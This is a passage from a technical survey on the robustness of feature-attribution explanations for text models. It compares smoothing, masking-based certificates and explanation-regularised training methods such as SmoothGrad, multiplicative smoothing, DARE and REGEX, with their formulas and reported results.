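| Transformer | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

SmoothGrad gave the transformer its most stable explanations on both tasks, but it made the QRNN's less stable and had a mixed effect on the LSTM's. On images, by contrast, Yeh and colleagues found that averaging never made a map more sensitive. The transformer result is the best direct evidence that SmoothGrad can make text explanations more robust, but it comes from ordinary swaps in only 24 verb templates and 254 pronoun templates. A search for the most harmful swap might have given much lower correlations.

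The study also shows that agreement with a reference isn't a reliable measure of robustness, because one can improve while the other worsens. Ding and Koehn checked whether the highest-scoring noun matched the predicted form, such as a singular noun for a singular verb. For the LSTM on the verb templates, SmoothGrad raised the share of correct cases from 30% to 95% but lowered the correlation under swaps from 0.53 to 0.48. For the QRNN on pronouns, it raised the share from 24% to 79% but lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.18.

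Ding and Koehn also compared each model's explanations with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. This comparison measures stability when the model changes, rather than when the text is edited. With plain gradients, the explanations from the 16-layer transformer and its 4-layer imitation had correlations of 0.10 to 0.29, depending on the data. SmoothGrad raised these correlations to between 0.57 and 0.69. For the QRNN, it mostly lowered the correlations, to between 0.01 and 0.14.

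### Question answering and steering

*QUACKIE*, a benchmark by Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), uses models that decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The sentence with the answer should be the most important one, so no person has to label the evidence. On the SQuAD data, summing the plain gradient over each sentence picked the right sentence for 74.7% of passages with a RoBERTa model and 91.1% with an ALBERT model. SmoothGrad scored 61.0% with RoBERTa and 91.3% with ALBERT.

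Rychener and colleagues remark that SmoothGrad brought little improvement, perhaps because adding up scores over a sentence already removes noise. For RoBERTa, however, it lowered the result by 7 to 14 percentage points on all five data sets. They used only five noisy copies per passage, compared with 30 in the translation study, so the averages may still have been noisy. *QUACKIE* measures agreement with a reference, not robustness.

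The most recent comparison, *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), measures how useful attributions are for steering a language model. The method selects the three tokens that push the model most strongly towards a good answer and the three that push it most strongly towards a bad one. It then hides these tokens and uses the resulting change in the model's internal activations to steer its later answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on three tests of truthfulness, toxicity and use of context was 50.1% without steering, 52.8% with randomly chosen tokens, 55.4% with plain gradients, 58.2% with SmoothGrad and 59.8% with Integrated Gradients.

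SmoothGrad found more useful tokens than the plain gradient in a modern language model. Nguyen and colleagues did not edit the texts to check whether the same tokens would still rank highest, so the result does not directly measure robustness.

### Stability under noise and under rewording

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for language models that predict the next token. It scores each token by combining how much attention flows from it to the prediction, the second derivatives at its embedding, and how far the predicted probabilities move without it. HETA does not average over noise, but its stability tests help to interpret the methods that do.

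One test measured the standard deviation of each token's score when Gaussian noise was added to the embeddings. Another compared active sentences with their passive versions and measured the rank correlation between the scores of corresponding words.

| Version | Variation under noise (lower is better) | Correlation, active and passive (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.025 | 0.91 |
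| Attention flow only | 0.031 | 0.72 |
| Second derivatives only | 0.087 | 0.54 |
| Change in probabilities only | 0.022 | 0.70 |

The version of HETA that varied least under noise did considerably worse than full HETA under rewording. An explanation that changes little under embedding noise can therefore still change when the sentence is reworded. The noise figures also depend on the scale of the scores, as Max-Sensitivity does.

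The correlation of 0.91 is high for a change that reorders the whole sentence. The test doesn't require the predicted token to stay the same, though, and it doesn't search for a harmful rewording.

Pramanik and colleagues also varied the settings that control how a model picks its next word, such as temperature. HETA's quality scores changed by less than 1%, compared with about 2% to 5% for nine other methods. Those scores measure the explanations' average quality, so individual explanations could change a lot without affecting them.

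### Random masks instead of noise

Masking avoids the question of how far apart two words are. A hidden word provides no information, whatever it was. In 2023, Xue, Alur and Wong, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, used this idea to build a smoothed classifier with a provable guarantee. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$ and hides it otherwise. With $h$ as the original classifier, $s$ as a random list of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ for multiplication feature by feature, the smoothed classifier is

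$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[h(x \odot s)\big], \qquad \Pr[s_i = 1] = \lambda$$

An explanation here is a set of selected features, for example the top quarter of a SHAP ranking. The guarantee covers the case where the classifier is given only those features and others are then added. If one feature is added, the random mask hides it again with probability $1-\lambda$, and $h$ receives the same input as before. Otherwise, a class probability can change by at most 1. The smoothed probability can therefore change by at most $\lambda$, and adding $r$ features can change it by at most $\lambda r$.

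In the worst case, the top class loses $\lambda r$ and the runner-up gains as much. If their smoothed probabilities are $g_A$ and $g_B$, the prediction survives as long as $r$ is below

$$R = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1/4$, $g_A = 0.85$ and $g_B = 0.10$, the radius is 1.5, so adding any one feature does not change the prediction. A smaller $\lambda$ gives a larger radius but hides more of the input.

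Even a perfectly confident classifier can't have a radius above $1/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1/8$ the limit is four features. Xue and colleagues divide each image into 64 patches, so four patches are 6% of the image, while four tokens would be 20% of a 20-token tweet.

Adding Gaussian noise to the mask would not give the same guarantee. A hidden feature has a mask value of 0, and noise might change this to 0.1, so the classifier would receive a faint version of the feature.

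Xue and colleagues also found a way to avoid sampling error. The proof requires each feature to be present with probability $\lambda$, but the features don't have to be independent of each other, so a small set of chosen masks is enough. For the four words of "a good old film" and $\lambda = 1/2$, four masks can keep words 1 and 2, words 2 and 3, words 3 and 4, and words 4 and 1. Each word appears in exactly half of the masks, and averaging the four predictions gives the exact smoothed value. Xue and colleagues used 64 masks, far fewer than the 100,000 noisy copies in Cohen and colleagues' certificates.

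Masking is riskier for text than for images because the evidence for a text's label can be a single word, while an object in a photograph usually covers many patches. Suppose a classifier labels the same sentence positive only if the word "good" is visible. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the smoothed probability of "positive" is one half, and the certified radius is zero. With $\lambda = 1/4$, three quarters of the masks hide "good", so the smoothed classifier labels the sentence negative.

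Xue and colleagues tested a vision transformer and ResNet50 on ImageNet, and RoBERTa on the sentiment of tweets, after training the models on partly hidden inputs. Accuracy fell as they hid more of the input, and it fell more for ResNet50 than for the two transformers. The certificates were conservative, since when the researchers searched for features that would change the prediction, they often had to add up to half of the input. On the vision transformer, masking protected the prediction better than additive noise. Stable explanations tended to require the fewest features with SHAP and the most with the plain gradient, but the differences were often small.

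### A different meaning of stability

Xue and colleagues call an explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when features are added to the explanation. Stability neither implies nor follows from robustness as defined at the start, which requires the explanation itself to change little after a small edit to the input.

Suppose a classifier labels a text positive if it contains "good" or "wonderful", and the text is the review "a good film with a wonderful cast". The explanations {good} and {wonderful} are both stable, because adding more words to either never removes the word already there. If an edit elsewhere in the review moved the explanation from one word to the other, both would pass the stability test, although they have no word in common. As Xue and colleagues point out, an explanation that selects every word is also stable, since there is nothing left to add.

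They give a second guarantee, for removing unselected features from the full input. Its radius has the same form, but $g_A$ and $g_B$ are now the smoothed probabilities for the full input. This guarantee describes the classifier rather than the explanation, because the selected features don't appear in the formula and two different explanations of one prediction get the same radius.

### Counting how often the prediction survives

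Jin and colleagues developed soft stability as a less cautious alternative that measures how often the prediction stays the same, rather than whether it always does. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of all possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. In one of their examples, a vision transformer recognises a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selects, but predicts "coral reef" after three more patches are added.

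Estimating the rate takes three steps:

1. Draw $N$ random additions of up to $r$ features, each equally likely.
2. Run the original classifier on the selected features plus each addition.
3. Record the share of cases in which the prediction stays the same.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

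An error of 0.1 with 90% confidence requires 150 samples, regardless of the size of the model or the input. The classifier doesn't need to be smoothed, so the result applies to the one people actually use.

Jin and colleagues also use the method for the stricter kind of stability. If all of 22 random additions preserve the prediction, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of additions would change it. This is weaker than the name "hard stability" suggests. An image of 64 patches with 16 selected has 18,473 possible additions of up to three patches, so more than 1,800 additions could still change the prediction. A certificate in the sense used for images would have to show that none do.

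They report that their method gives stronger guarantees than multiplicative smoothing on vision and language tasks. Part of the advantage comes from guaranteeing less, since the guarantee allows a few harmful additions. The stability rate is still useful for comparing explanations, since LIME and SHAP can select largely the same patches but have quite different rates.

Mild masking can raise the rate further. Jin and colleagues prove that if $1 - Q/\gamma$ is a lower bound on the rate for the original classifier, then $1 - \lambda Q/\gamma$ is a lower bound for the smoothed classifier. Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of features kept, $\gamma$ is the distance to the decision boundary, and $Q$ reflects how strongly added features affect the score. If $Q/\gamma$ is 0.4, keeping half of the features raises the bound from 0.6 to 0.8.

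However, the theorem treats $\gamma$ as fixed, and masking can also move a prediction towards the boundary. In "a good old film", hiding half of the words lowered the probability of "positive" from 1 to one half, which puts the prediction on the boundary.

### Voting on subsets of words

*EnsembleSHAP* (March 2026) explains classifiers that label many random subsets of a text's words and take a majority vote. Its score for a word comes from the same votes, so it requires no further runs of the model. Each subset that votes for the predicted label divides its vote equally among its $k$ words:

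$$A_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\Pr\big[\,i \in z \ \text{and}\ h(z) = y\,\big]$$

Here $z$ is a random subset of $k$ words, $h(z)$ its label and $y$ the label to explain.

"A good old film" has six subsets of two words. The three that contain "good" vote positive. "Good" gets half a vote from each, or $3 \cdot \tfrac12 / 6 = 1/4$. Every other word appears with "good" once and gets $\tfrac12/6 = 1/12$. The scores add up to $1/4 + 3/12 = 1/2$, which is the share of subsets that vote positive.

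*EnsembleSHAP* addresses a different threat from an attribution attack. Here, the attacker changes the prediction and wants the explanation to hide the words responsible.

Suppose ties count as positive, and the attacker replaces "old" with a trigger word that makes every subset containing it vote negative. Four of the six subsets now vote negative, so the prediction changes. In the explanation of the new label, the trigger ranks first with a score of 1/4, followed by "a" and "film" with 1/6 each and "good" with 1/12.

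The attacker can't avoid leaving some trace of this kind. Changing words doesn't affect the vote of any subset that contains none of them, so all the votes that the new label gains come from subsets with at least one changed word. If the label's share of the vote rises from $p$ to $p'$, the scores of the changed words therefore add up to at least $(p'-p)/k$. In the example, this minimum is 1/12, and the trigger's score is three times as high.

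However, a word with a high score does not always rank above the others. If the attacker replaces "good" with "dull" instead, all six subsets vote negative and all four words score 1/4. The reader then cannot tell from the explanation which word changed, because the attack worked by removing evidence.

The same counting also limits how far an explanation can move when the prediction stays the same. Replacing one word affects the score of another only through subsets that contain both. In a text of $n$ words, the other word's score can therefore change by at most

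$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{k-1}{n(n-1)}$$

while the highest possible score is $1/n$. With 20 words and subsets of five, a score can reach 0.05 and change by at most 0.011. This bound holds for any replacement word, so it needs neither embeddings nor a list of synonyms. It covers the exact scores, and estimating them from a sample of subsets adds some random error. The replaced word's own score has no such protection.

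This kind of robustness limits the classifier's ability to use combinations of words. With 20 words and subsets of five, "not" and "good" appear together in only 5% of subsets, while "good" appears without "not" in 20%. Unless other words compensate, the vote will tend to treat "not good" as praise. The explanation would be faithful to the vote, but the vote could differ from the same model's prediction on the full text. Larger subsets preserve more combinations but weaken the bound.

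Other recent certificates for text cover only the predicted label. *CluCERT* certifies a language model's prediction against synonym substitutions, and *AdaptDel* deletes random words to certify a prediction against insertions, deletions and substitutions. Neither bounds how much an explanation can change while the label stays the same.

### Medians instead of means

A few extreme scores can dominate an average. If five noisy copies of a text give a word the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, the mean is 1.16 and the median is 0.2. MeTFA, the method from *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), therefore replaces the mean with a test of the median.

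A word's median score can be tested against a threshold by treating the noisy copies like coin tosses. If the median did not exceed the threshold, the word's score in each copy would have at most a one-half chance of exceeding it. The chance of this happening in at least nine out of ten copies would then be at most 11/1024, or about 1%. Nine or ten such copies are therefore good evidence that the word matters, and no single extreme score can produce that result. However, SmoothGrad's average is the gradient of a blurred function, while a list of medians need not be the gradient of any such function, so it is less clear which model the map explains.

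The paper also applies MeTFA to a recurrent text model. MeTFA is one of the few image smoothing methods whose original paper includes text, but results from a recurrent network are weak evidence about transformers, because SmoothGrad affected the two so differently in Ding and Koehn's tests. The median test also depends on which random changes the user chooses. It can show that a word's score is usually high under those changes, but it doesn't protect against an edit chosen specifically to lower the score.

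## Training text models to have robust explanations

Regularisation, the other method from image models, changes the model itself. For text, training has to search for harmful word substitutions instead of harmful pixel changes. *DARE*, by Ivankay and colleagues, does this by adapting FAR to medical texts, and is the most direct test of an image method on text.

### Searching over words instead of pixels

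For images, Ivankay and colleagues searched by following the gradient, but in text such steps usually end between words. *DARE* therefore uses the gradient only to decide which words to replace, and a masked language model proposes the replacements:

1. Rank the words by how strongly a small shift in their embeddings would change the attribution.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, skipping stop words such as "the", and ask the masked language model for five words that fit the context.
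3. Discard any substitute that changes the prediction, and keep the one that moves the attribution furthest.
4. Continue with the next word until 5% of the words have changed.

Medical vocabulary is unusual, so Ivankay and colleagues chose a different masked language model for each data set, based on how well it predicted hidden words. The best one for cancer abstracts had the right word among its top five predictions 91% of the time.

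During training, the search also looks for texts that the model misclassifies. With $\mathcal{N}(s)$ as the set of permitted variants of text $s$, $\ell$ as the classification loss and $d$ as the cosine distance between attributions, it looks for

$$s^* = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in \mathcal{N}(s)} \Big\{(1-\gamma)\,\ell(\tilde s, y;\theta) + \gamma\, d\big(A(\tilde s), A(s)\big)\Big\}$$

and training then adjusts the weights to solve

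$$\min_\theta \sum_s \Big\{(1-\delta)\,\ell(s^*, y;\theta) + \delta\, d\big(A(s^*), A(s)\big)\Big\}$$

Setting $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to 0 gives ordinary adversarial training. Suppose one variant has a loss of 0.2 and an attribution distance of 0.4, and another has a loss of 1.5 and a distance of 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.85$, they score 0.37 and 0.31, so the search picks the first, which disturbs the explanation more, whereas adversarial training would pick the second because its loss is higher.

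Both formulas use Integrated Gradients as the attribution, summed over each word's embedding. The search over words is discrete, but once the words are fixed, the attribution distance is a differentiable function of the weights.

### Results on medical texts

Ivankay and colleagues tested three fine-tuned encoders, each with 108 to 149 million parameters:

- On Hallmarks of Cancer, the model reads one of 1,852 research abstracts and marks which of ten characteristics of cancer it discusses.
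- On Drug Reviews, the model predicts how satisfied a patient was with a medicine, on a scale with five levels. There are 215,063 reviews.
- On MIMIC-III, the model assigns any of 50 medical codes to a hospital discharge summary. The summaries average about 2,500 words, and the search could change only 0.5% of them.

The table gives the average cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the search. The last column gives the F1 score on unaltered texts.

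| Data set | Training | Gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Attention | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of Cancer | Ordinary | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| | Adversarial | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| | FAR | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Drug Reviews | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| | Adversarial | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
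| | FAR | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| MIMIC-III | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | Adversarial | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

FAR made every kind of explanation more stable on the two data sets with shorter texts, although its training used only Integrated Gradients. Adversarial training accounted for most of the gain in the stability of Integrated Gradients on Hallmarks of Cancer, but for almost none of it on Drug Reviews.

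On MIMIC-III, adversarial training left the similarity of Integrated Gradients maps at zero. Ivankay and colleagues report no result for FAR on this dataset, likely because it needs too much memory. They describe FAR as a bottleneck without large GPUs because it has to store the computations of several forward and backward passes during training. On Hallmarks of Cancer, FAR processed 4 texts at a time, compared with 32 for adversarial training, and the MIMIC-III model takes inputs up to 16 times as long.

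The robustness constant, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the text, makes adversarial training look better on MIMIC-III than the similarities do. For Integrated Gradients, the constant fell from 2.8 to 2.5, even though the explanations changed just as much. Their cosine similarity was zero in both cases, which gives an attribution distance of 0.5. The constant fell because the altered texts were slightly less similar to the originals, which raised the text distance from 0.18 to 0.20.

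### Do the gains show robustness?

Ivankay and colleagues trained FAR with the same search they used for evaluation, including the same masked language model, number of candidates and limit on changed words. Adversarial training used the same language model, but its search targeted the classification loss. This gave FAR an advantage in the comparison, and a different attack might reduce its lead. An independent test could use texts found by attacking other models, since Ivánkay reports that altered texts also disturb the explanations of models they were not designed for. *DARE* gives no guarantee either, and acknowledges in its limitations section that a stronger attack could succeed.

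FAR also altered more of the texts in each batch than adversarial training did (60% versus 30%), so some of its lead may come from training on more altered texts.

The objective that produced the large gain on Drug Reviews is also unclear. The appendix lists the method there as AAT, the version of FAR that trains only for robust attributions, but gives $\gamma = 0$ and $\delta = 0.7$. By the formula above, $\gamma = 0$ means that the search was only for misclassified texts, regardless of how their explanations changed. Either the reported values follow a different convention, or penalising the change in the explanation on ordinary adversarial texts was enough to produce the gain.

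FAR slightly improved the F1 score on Drug Reviews but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.73 on Hallmarks of Cancer. Precision on Hallmarks of Cancer fell from 0.78 to 0.62 while recall stayed at about 0.9, so the model assigned more wrong labels. The extra labels may also raise the measured robustness by making an attack harder. The explanation of an abstract is the sum of the attributions for all its predicted labels, and an altered abstract counts only if it keeps the whole set of labels.

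The substitutes are also not always synonyms. In one review of a diabetes drug, the search against the FAR model replaced "blood sugar" with "blood pressure" and "essential oil" with "olive oil". Training that penalises any change in the explanation after such substitutions can teach a model to treat different medical facts alike.

Ivankay and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. They assume that the attribution methods reflect the model's behaviour to some extent, and leave to future work whether more robust attributions are also more faithful in other respects. The search never replaces stop words, so a model could make its explanations look more stable by shifting attribution to words such as "the". Removing the highest-scoring words and measuring the drop in confidence would show whether those words still mattered.

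### Training on pairs of similar texts

Ivankay and colleagues describe themselves as the first to train text classifiers for robust attributions, but Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, had already trained models to explain similar texts consistently. Their method, FLAT, gives each word $w$ in the vocabulary an importance $\phi_w$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the model sees the word during training. It then works as follows:

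1. Attack the model with word substitutions that change its prediction.
2. Train it to label both the original and the altered texts correctly.
3. Add a penalty $|\phi_w - \phi_{w'}|$ for every word $w$ that the attack replaced with $w'$.
4. Attack the new model and repeat, three to five times in all.

After training, the model multiplies each word's embedding by the word's importance. FLAT does not compute attributions during training. Chen and Ji checked afterwards whether Integrated Gradients and LIME gave consistent explanations. The table shows Kendall correlations between Integrated Gradients explanations before and after the TextFooler attack. TREC is a set of questions sorted by topic, and DeBERTa is a later encoder related to BERT.

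| Model | Training | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| | Adversarial | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| | FLAT | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| | Adversarial | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| | FLAT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Chen and Ji tested both models on four data sets against two attacks. Adversarial training lowered the correlation in 9 of the 16 cases and raised it in 4, while FLAT raised it in all 16. *DARE*'s finding that adversarial training never made explanations less stable may therefore not hold for other texts and attacks. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that outside image classification, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

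However, these pairs don't test robustness as defined at the start, because the attacks were designed to change the prediction. The ordinary BERT classified only 12% of AG News texts correctly under attack, so its prediction had changed for most of them. FLAT raised this figure to 32%, which could partly explain why its explanations were more consistent. The higher accuracy can't be the whole reason, since adversarial training reached 31% but made the explanations less consistent.

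FLAT also assumes that a word is equally important wherever it occurs. In one example, the attack replaced "treat" with "cure" in "jacquot's tosca is a treat". The penalty then makes the importance of "treat" and "cure" more similar in every text, even where only one of them expresses an opinion.

### Training attention to be stable

Researchers have also trained attention weights directly. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020) applies adversarial training to the attention layer of recurrent text models by perturbing the attention weights instead of the words. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, learn replacement weights $\tilde w$ for a model's ordinary attention $w$. With $y(\cdot)$ as the prediction, they minimise

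$$D\big(y(\tilde w), y(w)\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k}(w,\tilde w) + \lambda_1 \max_{\|\delta\|\le R} D\big(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w+\delta)\big)$$

The first term keeps the predictions the same, and the second keeps the highest weights on the same words. The third requires the prediction to stay stable when the attention weights change, but a robust explanation needs the attention to stay stable when the text changes.

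Hu and colleagues tested that separately by replacing one random word with its nearest synonym. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between BERT's attention weights before and after the replacement, which is zero if the weights don't change and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms.

| Training | Emotion | SST | Hate speech | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.628 | 0.315 | 0.491 | 0.585 |
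| Adversarial, on embeddings | 0.004 | 0.175 | 0.111 | 0.473 |
| Adversarial, on attention | 0.082 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| SEAT | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

SEAT's F1 score was either higher than that of ordinary attention or within 0.01 of it. SEAT also did better on tests that remove the words with the highest weights or keep only those words.

The near-zero divergences are hard to reconcile with SEAT's second aim, which is to match the top words of ordinary attention. On the Emotion data, replacing one word with a synonym changed the ordinary attention almost as much as possible, so its top words must often have changed too. SEAT's weights hardly changed, so in those cases they can't have matched the top words both before and after the replacement. The divergences would also be close to zero if SEAT's weights were nearly uniform, as the vision transformers' baseline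 attention maps were. And because the synonyms were chosen at random, the test provides little evidence about the worst case.

### Guiding training with explanations

Explanation-guided training uses attributions as a signal for what the model should rely on. Many such methods compare them with evidence marked by people. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, instead use the model's own Integrated Gradients scores. Their method, REGEX, minimises

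$$\ell + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$$

The two middle terms are meant to make the model robust. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}$ penalises the length of the loss gradient and the size of the weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ penalises the largest change in the prediction within a small region around the embeddings. The region's radius is only 0.00001, so it contains no other words. The guidance term is

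$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(a(x), \mathrm{IG}(x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(a(\tilde x), \mathrm{IG}(x)\big)$$

where $a$ is the model's attention and $\tilde x$ is the text with the 15% lowest-scoring tokens masked. It pulls the attention towards the Integrated Gradients scores, both with and without the tokens that these scores treat as unimportant. Training takes 2.1 times as long as usual.

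Li and colleagues measured faithfulness on six sets of reviews. One of their measures, sufficiency, is how much of the model's confidence remains when only the top-ranked words are kept. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 for the full text, 0.80 for the top words and 0.50 for an empty text. Compared with the empty text, the full text adds 0.45 and the top words add 0.30, so the sufficiency is 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67. The table compares Integrated Gradients with a random ranking of the words.

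| Data set | Ordinary: random | Ordinary: Integrated Gradients | REGEX: random | REGEX: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Yelp | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Amazon, digital music | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Amazon, pantry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Amazon, instruments | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

On the first three data sets, Integrated Gradients rose well above the random ranking. On the pantry reviews, its score almost doubled, but the random ranking's score improved even more and ended up higher. REGEX had made the model more confident on shortened texts, whichever words remained. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) similarly warns that differences in these scores between BERT and RoBERTa reflect how each model reacts to repeated masking, not how interpretable it is. DeepLIFT's scores are better evidence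 for REGEX, because DeepLIFT's lead over the random ranking grew on all six data sets.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On SST, DeepLIFT's sufficiency was 0.71 with the full method, 0.64 without the guidance term and 0.42 without the two robustness terms. But removing only one of those two terms lowered it to 0.31 or 0.32, which is worse than the score with both removed. They suggest that the terms interact or that the scores vary from run to run.

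The REGEX experiments tested explanation robustness by comparing retrained models instead of edited texts. Across four BERT models with different initialisations, REGEX raised the average overlap of the top quarter of tokens from 0.36 to 0.49. The experiments also included attacks with edited texts, but only to change the models' predictions. REGEX reduced the attack's success rate on IMDB reviews from 12% to 3%, while accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 96% to 93%. Whether REGEX protects explanations against word substitutions remains untested.

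### Later work and decoder models

Later studies have developed parts of this approach separately. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine adversarial training, a penalty on changes in the explanation and guidance towards meaningful regions, but only for images. They argue that stability alone is not enough, because a stable explanation may show that the model consistently relies on the wrong features. For text, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) trains recurrent and convolutional networks and BERT to resist word substitutions, but measures only their prediction accuracy. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) regularises text classifiers to make their explanations agree better with people's,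 rather than to keep them stable under edits.

Nobody appears to have published a method that trains decoder models to have robust attributions. Work on these models has focused on the attribution method instead. For example, in *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) add bounded noise to the embeddings and score the tokens by how well the model withstands the noise. They tested this on six large language models without retraining any.

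Applying FAR to such models would take a lot of computation. Its training step differentiates through Integrated Gradients, which itself needs many gradients of the model, and an 8-billion-parameter decoder is more than 50 times as large as the biggest model in *DARE*. A decoder prompted to label texts also uses the same weights for many other tasks, so an experiment would have to check whether stabilising its explanations on one task makes it worse at the others.
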